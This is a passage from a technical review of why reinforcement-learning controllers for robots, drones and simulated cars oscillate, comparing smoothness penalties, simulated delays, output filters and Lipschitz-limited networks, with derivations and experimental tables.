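T · ln Σ exp(x_i / T)

where x_i is the weighted penalty of sample i and T is the batch average, treated as a constant. For four penalties of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, T is 1. The largest then contributes 71% of the weight in the gradient, compared with 25% under an ordinary average.

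Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the result on a double pendulum, a one-legged hopper and a swimmer with 15 segments. They used two actor-critic algorithms and 20 random seeds, and they added noise to the observations when testing the trained policies. L2C2-v2 gave smoother commands than unpenalised training in all six combinations of task and algorithm. It also improved task performance in all but the hopper with the SAC-based algorithm. The original L2C2 had almost no effect. The simplified version smoothed the commands in five of the six combinations and left performance almost unchanged.

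No single repair significantly improved the original method, so the repairs work mainly in combination. The new divergence and the emphasis on worst cases mattered most. The new weighting had little effect, perhaps because it raises the average weight less than intended.

LCP gave inconsistent results and caused jitter on the double pendulum with one of the algorithms. The researchers attribute this to LCP's extremely small neighbourhood. However, they set LCP's weight so that training would work on the double pendulum and then used the same weight for the other tasks, so the test does not show how a well-tuned LCP would perform.

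In another test, on a simulated four-legged walker trained with SAC, increasing the penalty had little effect with the original L2C2. With L2C2-v2, it made the commands steadily smoother but reduced the return, which rewards speed.

They then trained walking controllers in simulation for a real Go2, a four-legged robot from Unitree. All the controllers kept the manufacturer's smoothness terms in the reward. In each of ten trials, the robot received six velocity commands, to move forwards, backwards, left and right and to turn in each direction. Each command lasted 1.5 seconds, with half-second pauses in between.

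With L2C2-v2, the robot followed commands about as accurately as without a policy penalty, but moved its joints more smoothly and with less torque and mechanical work. Its body had lower vertical acceleration, which suggests softer footfalls. The joints already moved more smoothly after 8,000 of the 20,000 training iterations, but the robot still tracked commands less accurately then and held its body at a tilt. The simplified L2C2 smoothed the motion slightly early on, but its results were worse on nearly every measure by the end of training.

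In a harder demonstration, with no pauses and twice the sideways speed, the robot without the penalty fell and the one with L2C2-v2 stayed upright. The ten trials repeat the same commands with trained policies, so they measure how consistently those policies behave but not how much results vary between training runs.

### What the temporal penalty does to neighbouring states

Ahn and colleagues remove the spatial term altogether. Their method, CATS, uses only the squared temporal penalty

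L_T = E‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²

and raises its weight in proportion to training progress. After k of K training steps, the weight is (k/K) · λ. The policy can first learn to earn reward and then become smoother, much as a designer might phase in a cost in the reward. CATS has one setting and added 19.8% to training time in their comparison, while five other smoothing methods added between 28.6% and 83.5%.

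The usual objection is that a temporal penalty leaves the policy sensitive to noise, because it limits the slope only in the direction of motion. Ahn and colleagues prove that it does more than this. Pick a next state s′ at random, then pick two states s₁ and s₂ independently from those that lead to it, each in proportion to how often it does so. Define

L_S = E‖μ(s₁) − μ(s₂)‖².

Their proposition is that L_S ≤ 2L_T. For the proof, hold s′ fixed and let m be the average action over the states that lead to it. The average squared distance from these actions to μ(s′) splits into their spread around m and the distance from m to μ(s′):

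E‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖² = E‖μ(s) − m‖² + ‖m − μ(s′)‖²

The cross term vanishes because μ(s) − m averages zero. For the same reason, two independent draws satisfy

E‖μ(s₁) − μ(s₂)‖² = 2E‖μ(s) − m‖².

Substituting this into the equation above it and averaging over s′ gives

L_T = ½L_S + E‖m − μ(s′)‖².

The last term cannot be negative, so L_S is at most 2L_T. Intuitively, two actions that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

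Suppose two states lead equally often to the same next state, and the policy outputs 0.2 and 0.6 in these two states and 0.5 in the next. Then L_T is the average of 0.3² and 0.1², which is 0.05. Two independent draws from the first two states differ half the time, so L_S is half of 0.4², or 0.08, which is below the limit of 0.10.

The proposition does not establish spatial smoothness, because it covers only states that share a next state. If the dynamics are deterministic and each state has only one possible predecessor, s₁ and s₂ are always the same, so L_S is zero for every policy, however steep. L_S is also an average over visited states, so it does not limit the policy's slope in directions in which the machine rarely moves but sensor noise may shift the measured state.

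States that share a next state may also be far apart. In the tracking problem, the ideal policy a = s moves every starting error to zero in one step. For starting errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, this first step gives L_T = 1/3 and L_S = 2/3, which is exactly the limit. Reducing L_T therefore has a spatial effect that works against the task, because it pulls together the actions for errors of −0.9 and 0.9, which should point in opposite directions.

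Ahn and colleagues connect the proposition with noise by assuming that nearby states often share possible next states, as they may when the dynamics are smooth and either the environment or the exploration is random. Their measurements of the policies' sensitivity to noise mostly support this. Where next states overlap too little, they suggest adding random noise to s′ inside the penalty. On two tasks, this made the policy less sensitive to noise but lowered its task performance.

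## Oscillation that appears on the real machine: noise, delay and filters

The clearest measured case of a policy that is smooth in simulation but shakes on the machine comes from the Boston drone. Mysore and colleagues also flew the drone with controllers trained using only one of the two CAPS terms. The table gives smoothness scores multiplied by 1,000, and lower is smoother.

| Controller | Simulation | Real flight | Increase |
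|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.29 | 0.4 | 1.4 times |
| Neuroflight | 3.23 | 4.3 | 1.3 times |
| PPO, temporal term only | 0.056 | 1.10 | 20 times |
| PPO, spatial term only | 0.021 | 0.37 | 18 times |
| PPO, both terms | 0.021 | 0.16 | 8 times |

In simulation, the controllers trained with the temporal term alone were about five times as smooth as the PID controller, but in flight they were almost three times as rough. The simulated and real manoeuvres may have differed, but this explains little of the trained controllers' twentyfold increase in roughness, because the PID controller's score rose by only 40%. Neither the reward nor the learning process had produced the roughness in simulation, so the remaining explanation is the difference between the simulated and real control loops. Neuroflight, by contrast, was already rough in simulation.

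The flights do not show which difference mattered. The usual candidates are delay, sensor noise and slow actuators, and the one-dimensional tracking problem shows the effect each can have.

### One step of delay

With one step of delay, the ideal policy a = s in the tracking problem repeats its six-step cycle forever, because the error s follows

s(t+1) = s(t) − s(t−1)

Now let the policy correct only a fraction k of the error, so that a = k·s. The error then follows s(t+1) = s(t) − k·s(t−1). Trying a solution of the form s(t) = zᵗ gives

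z² − z + k = 0.

When k is above ¼, the two roots are complex numbers of size √k. The error therefore swings back and forth, and each step multiplies the size of the swing by √k. The swing dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

| Gain k | Errors, starting from 0.3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.06, −0.42, −0.35, 0.16, 0.57 | grows |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3, −0.3, 0, 0.3 | repeats |
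| 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.15, 0, −0.08, −0.08, −0.04 | dies out |
| 0.25 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.23, 0.15, 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 | no overshoot |

Without the delay, any gain between 0 and 2 is stable. A delay of one step lowers the upper limit to 1, two steps to 0.62 and three steps to 0.45.

The gain is also the slope of this policy, and smoothness penalties reduce slopes. A penalty can therefore stop an oscillation that delay causes, even though nothing in the penalty represents delay. So when a smoothness penalty stops a real robot from oscillating, that alone does not show that the learning process caused the oscillation.

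Lowering the gain makes the controller slow. At k = 0.25, a tenth of the error remains after six steps. A better policy observes the command p that has not yet taken effect and outputs a = s − p. Starting at 0.3, the error then goes 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0, which is the fastest correction the delay allows.

### Noise and slow actuators

Delay also worsens the jitter from sensor noise. Suppose each reading contains an independent error of typical size 1. At a gain of 0.9, the typical tracking error rises from 0.9 without delay to 2.4 with one step of delay, because the noise keeps restarting a swing that dies out slowly. At a gain of 0.25, it rises only from 0.38 to 0.43. A simulator that includes only noise or only delay would miss most of this effect.

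Actuators add a lag of their own. *HiLo* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot to imitate human movement, represents motors that respond late under heavy load by

q(t) = (1 − β)·q(t−1) + β·a(t)

where a is the policy's command, q is the target that reaches the joint controller, and β is a random number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the joint target moves a tenth of the way to the command at each step. In the tracking problem, the policy a = s then swings with a period of about 20 steps, and each swing is about a third as large as the one a full cycle earlier. This oscillation is so slow that the smoothness score would barely register it.

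### Putting the delay into the simulator

If the simulator lacks a delay, the direct remedy is to add one. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025), a project on humanoid robots that walk to objects and reach for them, found that training with simulated delay was essential to keep the real robot from jittering. Random delays in every simulated environment made training difficult, but a constant delay of one step in half of the environments made training faster and still prevented the jitter. This directly supports the third view, because a change to the simulator removed the jitter, but the report gives no measurements of the jitter.

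Most projects randomise the delay along with other physical properties, a practice called domain randomisation, so that the policy has to work across a range of machines that ideally includes the real one. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) draws a delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds for each episode, based on the latency measured on the drone, and varies the thrust by up to 10% at every step. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) draws an actuator delay of 0 to 10 milliseconds at each reset. *Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (2026) varies sensor noise, motor strength and delay at the joint level, because detailed data on motors and gears does not exist for every robot.

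A policy that cannot detect the current delay needs a gain that is safe for the longest delay it may encounter. If the delay in the tracking problem may be anything from zero to three steps, the gain has to stay below 0.45, even on a machine with no delay. Choosing the size of random forces involves a similar trade-off. *HiLo* adds random torques of up to 10% of each motor's limit, a size chosen to balance robustness against smoothness.

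A history of observations and commands can remove the need for this caution, because the policy can use it to infer the delay and compensate for it. If the error changes by the amount of the latest command, there is no delay, and if it changes by the amount of the command before that, the delay is one step. With a fixed delay, one past command may be enough. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) executes every command at a fixed interval after the observation, and includes in the observation the action the robot is executing in the meantime.

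*Hovering Flight of Soft-Actuated Insect-Scale Micro Aerial Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the compensation into the training data instead. A conventional controller first flies a simulated robot without delay. The researchers then pair each state with the command the controller gave d steps later, where d is the delay. A policy trained by imitation on these pairs issues each command early enough to arrive on time. After refinement with PPO, the policy flew the real robot.

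*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) tested much longer delays, which varied randomly from 90 to 290 milliseconds. It trained a policy in simulation to help a robot arm follow an operator's arm, then ran the policy on a real Franka Panda arm without further training. Tracking errors were larger than in simulation, but the arm still followed the path. The researchers attribute this success partly to a simulator with the manufacturer's calibrated dynamics and partly to the policy's limited role, since it adds only a small torque correction to a conventional controller. The comparison did not measure jitter.

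### Filters on the output

Filtering a controller's commands to remove jitter before they reach the motors can cause oscillation or loss of control. Mysore and colleagues tested this on the tracking problem with a trained neural network. They tuned each filter so that a PID controller would settle without overshoot, then applied the filter to the network's output. A median filter and an exponential moving average caused small overshoots and oscillation. A finite impulse response (FIR) filter, which outputs a weighted sum of recent commands, made the network lose control completely.

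Mysore and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted to the dynamics it met in training and overreacted when the filter changed them. But lag alone can produce the same pattern, even with the linear policy a = s. An exponential moving average has the same formula as the actuator lag in *HiLo*, so it causes a swing that dies out. A plain average of the last w commands, the simplest FIR filter, is stable in the tracking problem only for gains below

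2w · sin²(90° / w).

The limit is 1.5 for three commands, 1.17 for four and 0.95 for five. Averaging five commands therefore makes the ideal policy unstable, and it oscillates in growing cycles of about ten steps. The filter removes rapid flicker but creates a slower oscillation because it delays every correction by two steps.

Shamass found that a moving average had to delay steering commands by about 0.84 seconds to match the smoothness of his own method on a simulated car. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 23 metres in that time. He applied the filter to recorded commands, so the car never drove with it, but a delay that long would be dangerous in traffic.

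Training with the filter lets the policy learn to allow for the lag if it observes enough of the past. The filter's output depends on earlier commands, so the current observation is no longer enough to determine what the machine will do next. Mysore and colleagues found that training could fail completely without this history. Including it worked on simple tasks, but they could not get it to work on the drone. Later projects have had more success, including the humanoid of Wu and colleagues, which learned several gaits with filtered commands.

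### Commands that build on the previous one

Another way to prevent jumps is to let the policy choose a change in the command instead of the command itself:

u(t) = u(t−1) + Δ·a(t), with −1 ≤ a(t) ≤ 1

Here u is the command sent to the motor, and Δ is the largest change allowed in one step. With Δ = 0.1 and a 50 Hz loop, moving from full reverse to full forward takes 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. The limit stops the controller from flipping between extremes at every step and needs no extra computation, but it also slows an emergency stop.

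Incremental commands can cause slow cycling if the policy does not observe u. Suppose the policy in the tracking problem sets the change in proportion to the error, so that u(t) = u(t−1) + k·s(t). The error then oscillates forever at any gain between 0 and 4, even without delay, because the command keeps building up until the error changes sign. A policy that observes the previous command can avoid this by choosing the change s(t) − u(t−1), which makes the new command equal to s(t) if Δ allows it.

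Discrete actions need a different approach, because there is nothing between "change lane" and "keep lane". *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* mixes an ordinary policy with a tendency to repeat the last action:

π(a | s, a_prev) = μ · [1 if a = a_prev, otherwise 0] + (1 − μ) · π_core(a | s)

The inertia μ lies between 0 and 1, and a second network chooses it from the state and the last action. If the core policy picks either of two actions with equal probability, it switches on half of the steps by itself, but with μ = 0.8 the controller switches on only a tenth. When a lane change is urgent, the second network can lower μ and let the core policy act.

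Training alternates between updating the core policy with the discrete version of SAC and, with the core fixed, updating the inertia network to increase the return of the mixed policy. The paper proves that, for every core policy, some choice of μ gives no more switching and no less return than the core policy alone. But μ = 0 in every state satisfies this by leaving the core policy unchanged, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

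The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. On four simulated driving tasks and four Atari games, it switched less often than DQN (a standard algorithm for discrete actions) and SAC, with similar returns over five runs each. The reduction was larger in heavier traffic. Setting a high minimum for μ reduced switching further but lowered the return. Versions of DQN and SAC that could choose to repeat an action for up to eight steps also switched less, but earned less reward for the same amount of training. At run time, the method needs only the extra network and the last action, although training has to estimate values for both policies.

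### Limits on the slope inside the network

An incremental command limits how fast the output can change. A network can also limit how strongly its output responds to the observation, which reduces its reaction to noise.

A neural network alternates between multiplying by matrices and applying simple functions such as tanh, whose slope never exceeds 1. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the matrices' spectral norms, the largest factors by which each matrix can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation keeps these norms within a limit. *TACO* (2025), a controller for acrobatic drones, checks every layer after each training update and scales down any matrix whose norm exceeds the limit k. The Lipschitz constant of a network with L layers then cannot exceed k^L times the factors that rescale the inputs and outputs. For four layers and k = 1.5, this limit is about 5 before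 rescaling. The extra work all takes place during training, so the trained controller runs as fast as any other network of its size.

The guarantee is often too cautious. Suppose one layer doubles its input in one direction and halves it in another, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the norms is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged. A designer who enforces the product rule may therefore get a much weaker controller than intended. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) describes layers with tighter bounds. In one of them, the Sandwich layer, individual matrices can have norms above 1 while the whole network stays within its limit.

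A single limit also applies in every state. A car may need a gentle response on an open road and a sharp one close to an obstacle, so a limit low enough for the first may be unsafe for the second. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, use a limit that can adjust. In its basic form, their network computes

a = K · f(o) / (‖J(o)‖ + ε)

where f(o) is the raw output for observation o, J is the Jacobian of f, K is the adjustable limit and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the raw output is 5o, for example, the Jacobian is 5 and the division leaves almost exactly o. With K = 0.5, the controller outputs 0.5o, whatever slope the raw network had.

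LipsNet produced much smoother actions than an ordinary network and works with most actor-critic algorithms. Its main computational overhead when running is calculating the Jacobian for every action, which could strain a small processor that controls motors hundreds of times a second.

### Networks with a built-in filter

Reducing the slope makes a controller less responsive to real changes as well as to noise. If the network removed the noise first, its response could be steeper. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore places a filter in front of the controller, inside the same network.

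According to a summary by Deep Paper, a website that explains research papers, the filter layer converts the most recent observations into frequency components with a Fourier transform, multiplies these by a trained matrix, and converts the result back into an observation. A penalty keeps the entries of the matrix small, so the network retains only the frequencies that help it earn reward. With an ordinary filter, an engineer has to choose the cut-off frequency by hand.

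The controller layer receives the filtered observation. It penalises the Jacobian during training instead of dividing by it as LipsNet does, so LipsNet++ does not have to compute the Jacobian at run time. LipsNet++ still has to store recent observations and perform the Fourier transforms at each step. Song and colleagues report smoother actions and better resistance to noise than earlier methods, both in simulation and on a small real vehicle. Deep Paper reports that, in one run with heavy artificial noise, the vehicle crashed with an ordinary network but completed the task with LipsNet++.

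Filtering observations adds lag, just as filtering commands does. Unlike the filters that failed on the tracking problem, the observation filter is trained together with the controller. Training can therefore weaken the filter if its lag reduces reward too much, but only if the simulator includes realistic noise and delay.

SmODE, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, developed, builds a filter into individual neurons. The name refers to ordinary differential equations. Each neuron's value x changes according to

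dx/dt = f · (g − x)

where g is the value towards which the neuron moves, and f determines how fast it gets there. Both depend on the neuron's inputs. The network solves the equation in six small steps for each action and starts from the neuron's value at the previous action. In a simplified case with constant f and g, a neuron with f = 0.5 covers 91% of the distance to g in those six steps, while one with f = 0.05 covers only 25%. The network can thus react quickly in some states and average out noise in others.

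Two penalties during training favour small values of f and a narrow range for g. The output layer of the full network also uses spectral normalisation, but this contributes little. On a simulated humanoid with the lower of two noise levels, removing the normalisation raised the average change between consecutive actions from 0.45 to 0.48.

Wang and colleagues tested the networks on a simulated car that had to follow a double lane change with noisy observations. They also tested model predictive control, which uses a model of the car to plan ahead at every step. Each cell gives the average change between consecutive actions, then the average return, over five random seeds.

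| Controller | Noise level 0.05 | Noise level 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.312 / −1.11 | 0.964 / −3.09 |
| LipsNet | 0.069 / −0.89 | 0.221 / −1.11 |
| SmODE | 0.061 / −0.78 | 0.176 / −0.93 |
| Model predictive control | 0.238 / −0.82 | 0.706 / −2.25 |

At the higher noise level, SmODE reduced the fluctuation by 82% compared with the ordinary network, and LipsNet reduced it by 77%. Limiting the slope, as LipsNet does, was therefore enough for most of the improvement on this task. The planner also fluctuated heavily, although it was not trained with reinforcement learning, so noisy observations can make a controller jitter without any fault in learning.

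On eight other simulated tasks, SmODE fluctuated least at both noise levels, though sometimes by a small margin. On a car-racing task with the lower noise, its fluctuation score was 0.83, against 0.85 for LipsNet and 0.88 for the ordinary network. Wang and colleagues adjusted SmODE's penalty weights and layer sizes for each task, which may have helped it. Training took two to three times as long as with an ordinary network, and the controller must run the six-step solver every time it acts.

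### A second policy that learns from filtered actions

A real-time filter lags because it can use only past values. Shamass avoids this in ZAPS-DA by filtering recorded actions during training, when later values are also available. He uses a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a quadratic curve to a window of actions and takes the curve's value at the centre. For steering, the window contains 17 actions: the current one, the eight before it and the eight after it. If the steering command rises steadily, the filtered value equals the original, whereas a plain average of the latest 17 commands would lag by eight steps, or 0.8 seconds at 10 Hz.

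An ordinary SAC policy learns to drive and supplies the actions. A second network learns to output a filtered version of each action from the current observation alone, and only this network controls the finished car. It needs no filter and no more computation than the original policy. In one test run, its steering lagged behind the original policy's by about one step. A designer can also train such a network for an existing policy.

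Shamass first tried to train a single policy for both purposes by penalising the difference between its action and the filtered action, with an automatically adjusted weight on the penalty. When he capped the weight, it stayed at the cap and the policy remained as jittery as before. Without the cap, the weight grew until the policy stopped learning to drive.

In a comparison over three training seeds, ZAPS-DA reduced steering jitter by a factor of 14.7, while the smoothest version of CAPS reduced it by a factor of 3.2. However, two versions of CAPS had higher average rewards (282 and 292) than ZAPS-DA (251) and plain SAC (252). Shamass had to lower the published CAPS weight about a hundredfold before training was stable.

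ZAPS-DA also crashed more often than plain SAC in all three seeds, with an average crash rate of 14% against 9%. Shamass considers the increase real, although it was statistically significant only when he pooled the episodes from all seeds. He attributes the increase to the filter, which weakens sudden braking as well as jitter. In a separate run with the throttle window widened from 7 actions to 17, the smoothed policy crashed in 39% of episodes, compared with 13% for the policy it imitated.

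In Shamass's other simulator, the car-following task, the smoothed policy earned about the same reward as the original and failed in one of 150 episodes, compared with three for the original. Neither simulator included sensor delay or actuator noise. ZAPS-DA avoids the lag of an output filter, but Shamass has not yet shown that its policy stays smooth on a real machine.

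## Reward or policy: what the direct comparisons show

Smoothness penalties, filters and better simulators have each reduced oscillation in some tests, but a remedy's success does not necessarily identify the cause. For example, a penalty on the policy's slope can also stop an oscillation caused by delay. Two disputes need more direct evidence: whether an oscillating controller earns more reward than a smooth one, and whether a smoothness penalty works better in the reward or in the policy's training objective.

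### Smoothing the policy under an unchanged reward

If the reward favours oscillation, smoothing the policy without changing the reward should lower the return. A benchmark of CAPS by Mysore and colleagues allows this check. It covers four algorithms, including TD3's predecessor DDPG, on four simulated tasks, with 11 agents trained for each combination of algorithm and task. Each cell in the table gives the average return without CAPS, then with it.

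| Algorithm | Pendulum | LunarLander | Reacher | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −146 / −188 | 217 / 182 | −4.3 / −5.0 | 225 / 253 |
| SAC | −140 / −166 | 278 / 282 | −6.0 / −6.3 | 3,366 / 4,209 |
| TD3 | −153 / −173 | 271 / 270 | −6.5 / −6.3 | 3,088 / 3,872 |
| PPO | −669 / −590 | 169 / 141 | −4.4 / −4.7 | 3,735 / 4,257 |

CAPS made the commands smoother in all 16 combinations. Return fell in nine and rose in seven, including all four on Ant, but returns varied widely between agents. If the spreads reported with these averages are standard deviations, the falls on Pendulum for DDPG, SAC and TD3 are about four to seven times their standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Each rise on Ant is less than twice its standard error, though the four combined are about 2.5 times their standard error.

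Mysore and colleagues attribute the smoothed agents' lower return on Pendulum to their taking longer to reach the goal, so the result need not mean that the reward favours oscillation. The best way to swing up a pendulum involves abrupt reversals, and a penalty that slows them lowers the return even if flicker at the top adds no reward. A tight limit on the policy's slope has a similar effect. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* reports that pendulum policies with a Lipschitz limit of 4 scored −157, against −153 without a limit, and that policies with a limit of 3 scored lower. Ahn and colleagues later smoothed SAC on Pendulum without losing return, although CAPS lost some in their tests too.

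In such a test, a single smooth policy that earns as much as the oscillating one shows that the oscillation is not needed to achieve that return. A lower return from a smooth policy is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one way of smoothing reduced the return.

The higher returns on Ant therefore suggest that the problem lay in the learner rather than the reward. The reward was the same with and without CAPS, so if the rises are real, better policies existed and ordinary training failed to find them. It is less clear that smoothness itself raised the returns. SAC's smoothness score on Ant improved by only 6% while its return rose by 25%, whereas PPO's score improved by 74% and its return by 14%. CAPS may have helped the learner in another way, such as by ruling out very uneven policies, which Shen and colleagues intended their own penalty to do.

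A smoothness penalty can improve optimisation enough to raise the return even when the reward favours jitter. Suppose jitter adds 50 to the return on some task, and the penalty removes it but helps the learner find a gait worth 800 more. The return then rises by 750, although the reward still favours jitter. A higher return after smoothing therefore proves that the original policy was not the best available, but it does not prove that the best policy is smooth.

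Tuning is another possible explanation. Mysore and colleagues chose the CAPS weights for each algorithm and task using an ablation study. They took the other settings from a public collection, but it was made for a different code library from the one that supplied most of their algorithms. Some baselines were clearly weak. DDPG earned 225 on Ant, where the other algorithms earned over 3,000, and PPO's returns on Pendulum had a spread of 552. Almost any extra penalty might help a badly tuned learner. Ahn and colleagues used tuned versions of PPO and SAC and still found no loss of average return, although they chose their penalty weight partly by the return it produced.

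### Smoothing only the critic

*POISE* (2026) adds a penalty to the critic's training and leaves the reward and the policy's objective unchanged. TD3 trains its policy to maximise the critic's value estimate, so if the action with the highest estimate changes abruptly from one state to the next, the policy's action tends to change abruptly too.

Let u be the change, between two consecutive states, in the critic's slope with respect to the action. Let B be the curvature of the critic's estimate around its peak. For small steps, the preferred action moves by about B⁻¹u, and keeping the old action instead loses about

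½ uᵀB⁻¹u

of estimated value. With a single action and u = 0.02, a curvature of 0.02 moves the preferred action by 1, and keeping the old action would lose only 0.01. With a curvature of 2, the preferred action moves by 0.01 and the loss is 0.0001. In the first case the command crosses half its range for a gain so small that an error in the critic could easily have created it.

POISE penalises uᵀB⁻¹u, using the recorded step and versions of it with some components reversed. Because the critic's estimate does not always curve downwards, POISE replaces each curvature with its absolute value and sets a minimum. An earlier method, PAVE, penalised changes of slope and lack of curvature separately.

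With TD3 on six tasks, POISE reduced the smoothness score on every task, by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. The return rose by 14% on Ant, fell by 11% on Hopper and showed no clear change on the other four tasks, though small losses there could have gone undetected. Only the critic's training had changed, so on most of these tasks the ordinary TD3 policy was fitting details of the critic that it did not need for its return. On Hopper, the reward may favour quick corrections, or the penalty may have erased differences between actions that the critic needed. The second explanation seems more likely, because Ahn and colleagues smoothed both PPO and SAC on Hopper without losing return.

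### The drone test

Mysore and colleagues' main evidence for penalising the policy instead of adding penalties to the reward comes from flights of the Boston drone. They kept Neuroflight's algorithm (PPO), network architecture and deployment software, but reduced its heavily engineered reward to a tracking-error term and a minimum-thrust term. They included the thrust term because the drone needed a baseline thrust of roughly 30% to compensate for gravity. Then they added CAPS, or just one of its terms, and trained ten agents for each version.

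These agents were compared with a PID controller, tuned by the standard Ziegler-Nichols method, and with the best Neuroflight agent, supplied by its developers. Tracking errors are in degrees per second, and the figures after ± show the spread across the ten agents.

| Controller | Error in simulation | Error in flight | Current in flight (amperes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 |
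| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| PPO, temporal term only | 11.36 ± 2.19 | 7.82 ± 2.42 | 7.59 ± 2.24 |
| PPO, spatial term only | 16.66 ± 4.57 | 14.85 ± 6.85 | 4.59 ± 2.70 |
| PPO, both terms | 9.26 ± 1.03 | 9.28 ± 2.31 | 4.86 ± 2.32 |

With both terms, the drone drew 79% less current than with Neuroflight, and its commands were about 27 times as smooth, but its tracking error was 79% larger. It drew 40% less current than with the PID controller, but its error was 85% larger. Mysore and colleagues considered an average error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight.

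The single-term versions suggest that some of the saving came from responding less. The spatial term alone gave the lowest current and by far the worst tracking, and it pushed the motor commands into separate bands. Agents trained with the temporal term alone tracked somewhat better than those trained with both terms, though the difference was within the spread between agents, and their commands became noisy on the real drone. With both terms, the average error was almost the same in flight as in simulation.

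CAPS was also more reliable than Neuroflight. All ten CAPS agents could fly, whereas most Neuroflight agents had failed on the real drone. Training finished within a million time steps, a tenth of the data that Neuroflight needed, and took about an eighth of the time.

These flights do not show whether a smoothness penalty works better in the reward or in the policy, because the CAPS agents had a simpler reward than Neuroflight as well as a penalty in the policy's objective. In simulation, Mysore and colleagues trained PPO on the tracking error alone, and adding CAPS greatly reduced the size and oscillation of the motor commands while tracking stayed similar. This shows that CAPS works when the reward omits smoothness. No flight tested the simple reward with an ordinary action-rate penalty, or Neuroflight's full reward with CAPS. Mysore and colleagues suspect that Neuroflight's agents had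 overfitted to a complicated reward, in which case simplifying the reward might have helped by itself.

The comparison also uses one selected agent for Neuroflight but the average of ten for the other method. This selection should favour Neuroflight, because a typical agent from its training could not fly safely, so the difference in reliability is convincing. But a single agent cannot show how much results vary, and its current of 22.87 amperes may not be typical of what a smoothness penalty in the reward can achieve.

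### Where the case against reward penalties comes from

Kobayashi and Yamanaka leave reward penalties out of their comparison of smoothing methods, saying it is well known that such penalties depend heavily on the task and "rarely yield sufficient results". They cite only the CAPS paper for this, so the evidence for the claim is mainly the drone test.

The Go2 robot experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that a policy penalty can add something to reward penalties. All the controllers kept the manufacturer's smoothness terms in the reward, and L2C2-v2 improved on what those terms achieved. The experiment did not test whether a policy penalty can replace them. In simulation, the effort cost in Hopper's reward was also raised to see whether the two kinds of penalty interfere, and L2C2-v2 still smoothed the commands.

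A stronger claim is that reward penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. Ahn and colleagues cite three papers for it: Song and colleagues' papers on LipsNet and its successor, LipsNet++, and *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*. But Song and colleagues attribute oscillation to causes that don't depend on sparse rewards. In the LipsNet paper they identify the network's high Lipschitz constant, and in the LipsNet++ paper they add observation noise as a second cause.

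The policy-inertia paper tested the claim on simulated driving with discrete actions. During training, the researchers subtracted 0.05 from the reward for every change of action, then evaluated the agents without this penalty. On a two-way road, the penalty reduced switching for DQN, SAC and their own method. At an intersection, where the reward is sparse, it was counterproductive. The researchers conjecture that the penalty disrupted the original reward and led the agents into a poor local optimum.

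A penalty of 0.05 per change of action is small if the agent earns 1 at every step, but if it earns 1 only at the end of the trip, twenty changes cancel the whole reward. A penalty that large relative to the reward could explain poor driving, just as action penalties stopped Seyde and colleagues' agents from exploring. It does not explain extra switching, because an agent that never changes its action avoids the penalty entirely.

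One possible explanation is that the agents could not observe their previous action, so they could not tell which choice incurred the penalty. Another is that the score divides the number of switches by episode length, so an agent that crashes after four steps with two switches scores 0.5, while one that drives for 20 steps with five switches scores 0.25. The experiment tested only one penalty size, so it shows that a reward penalty can backfire, but not that sparse rewards generally cause this.

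Many working machines use reward penalties. Kim and colleagues gave the smoothness term the same weight on seven legged robots and considered it crucial on real hardware. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), the training reward penalises activity in chosen frequency bands, including a high-frequency one. The researchers ran a learned controller on the real observatory for more than ten minutes and compared it with the standard controller. These results show that reward penalties can be sufficient, but not that they are better than penalties on the policy.

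### Both placements on the same tasks

Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*. They trained a simulated humanoid with PPO to imitate recordings of walking, a backflip and a table-tennis footwork drill. They describe reward penalties on action changes as the prevailing approach for legged robots, but object that the learner has to discover smooth behaviour through random exploration.

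Their alternative adds the sum of the squared entries of the policy's Jacobian J to the training loss. They compared it with LCP and with an action-rate penalty in the reward at three weights. The table shows the percentage of the command's energy above 10 Hz, averaged over three training runs. Xie and colleagues treat this part of the signal as unnatural because people cannot control their movements that fast.

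| Penalty | Walking | Backflip | Footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| In the reward, weight 0.01 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| In the reward, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| In the reward, weight 1 | 1.5 | failed to learn | 0.5 |
| On the policy, Jacobian | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| On the policy, LCP | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |

By this measure, the reward penalty at its best weight beat the Jacobian penalty on every motion. The best weight was 1 for walking and footwork but 0.1 for the backflip, where a weight of 1 prevented learning. This supports the complaint that reward penalties need tuning for each task, but contradicts the claim that they rarely suffice. The tuning was unequal, however, since the reward penalty was tried at three weights on each motion and the Jacobian penalty used one weight throughout.

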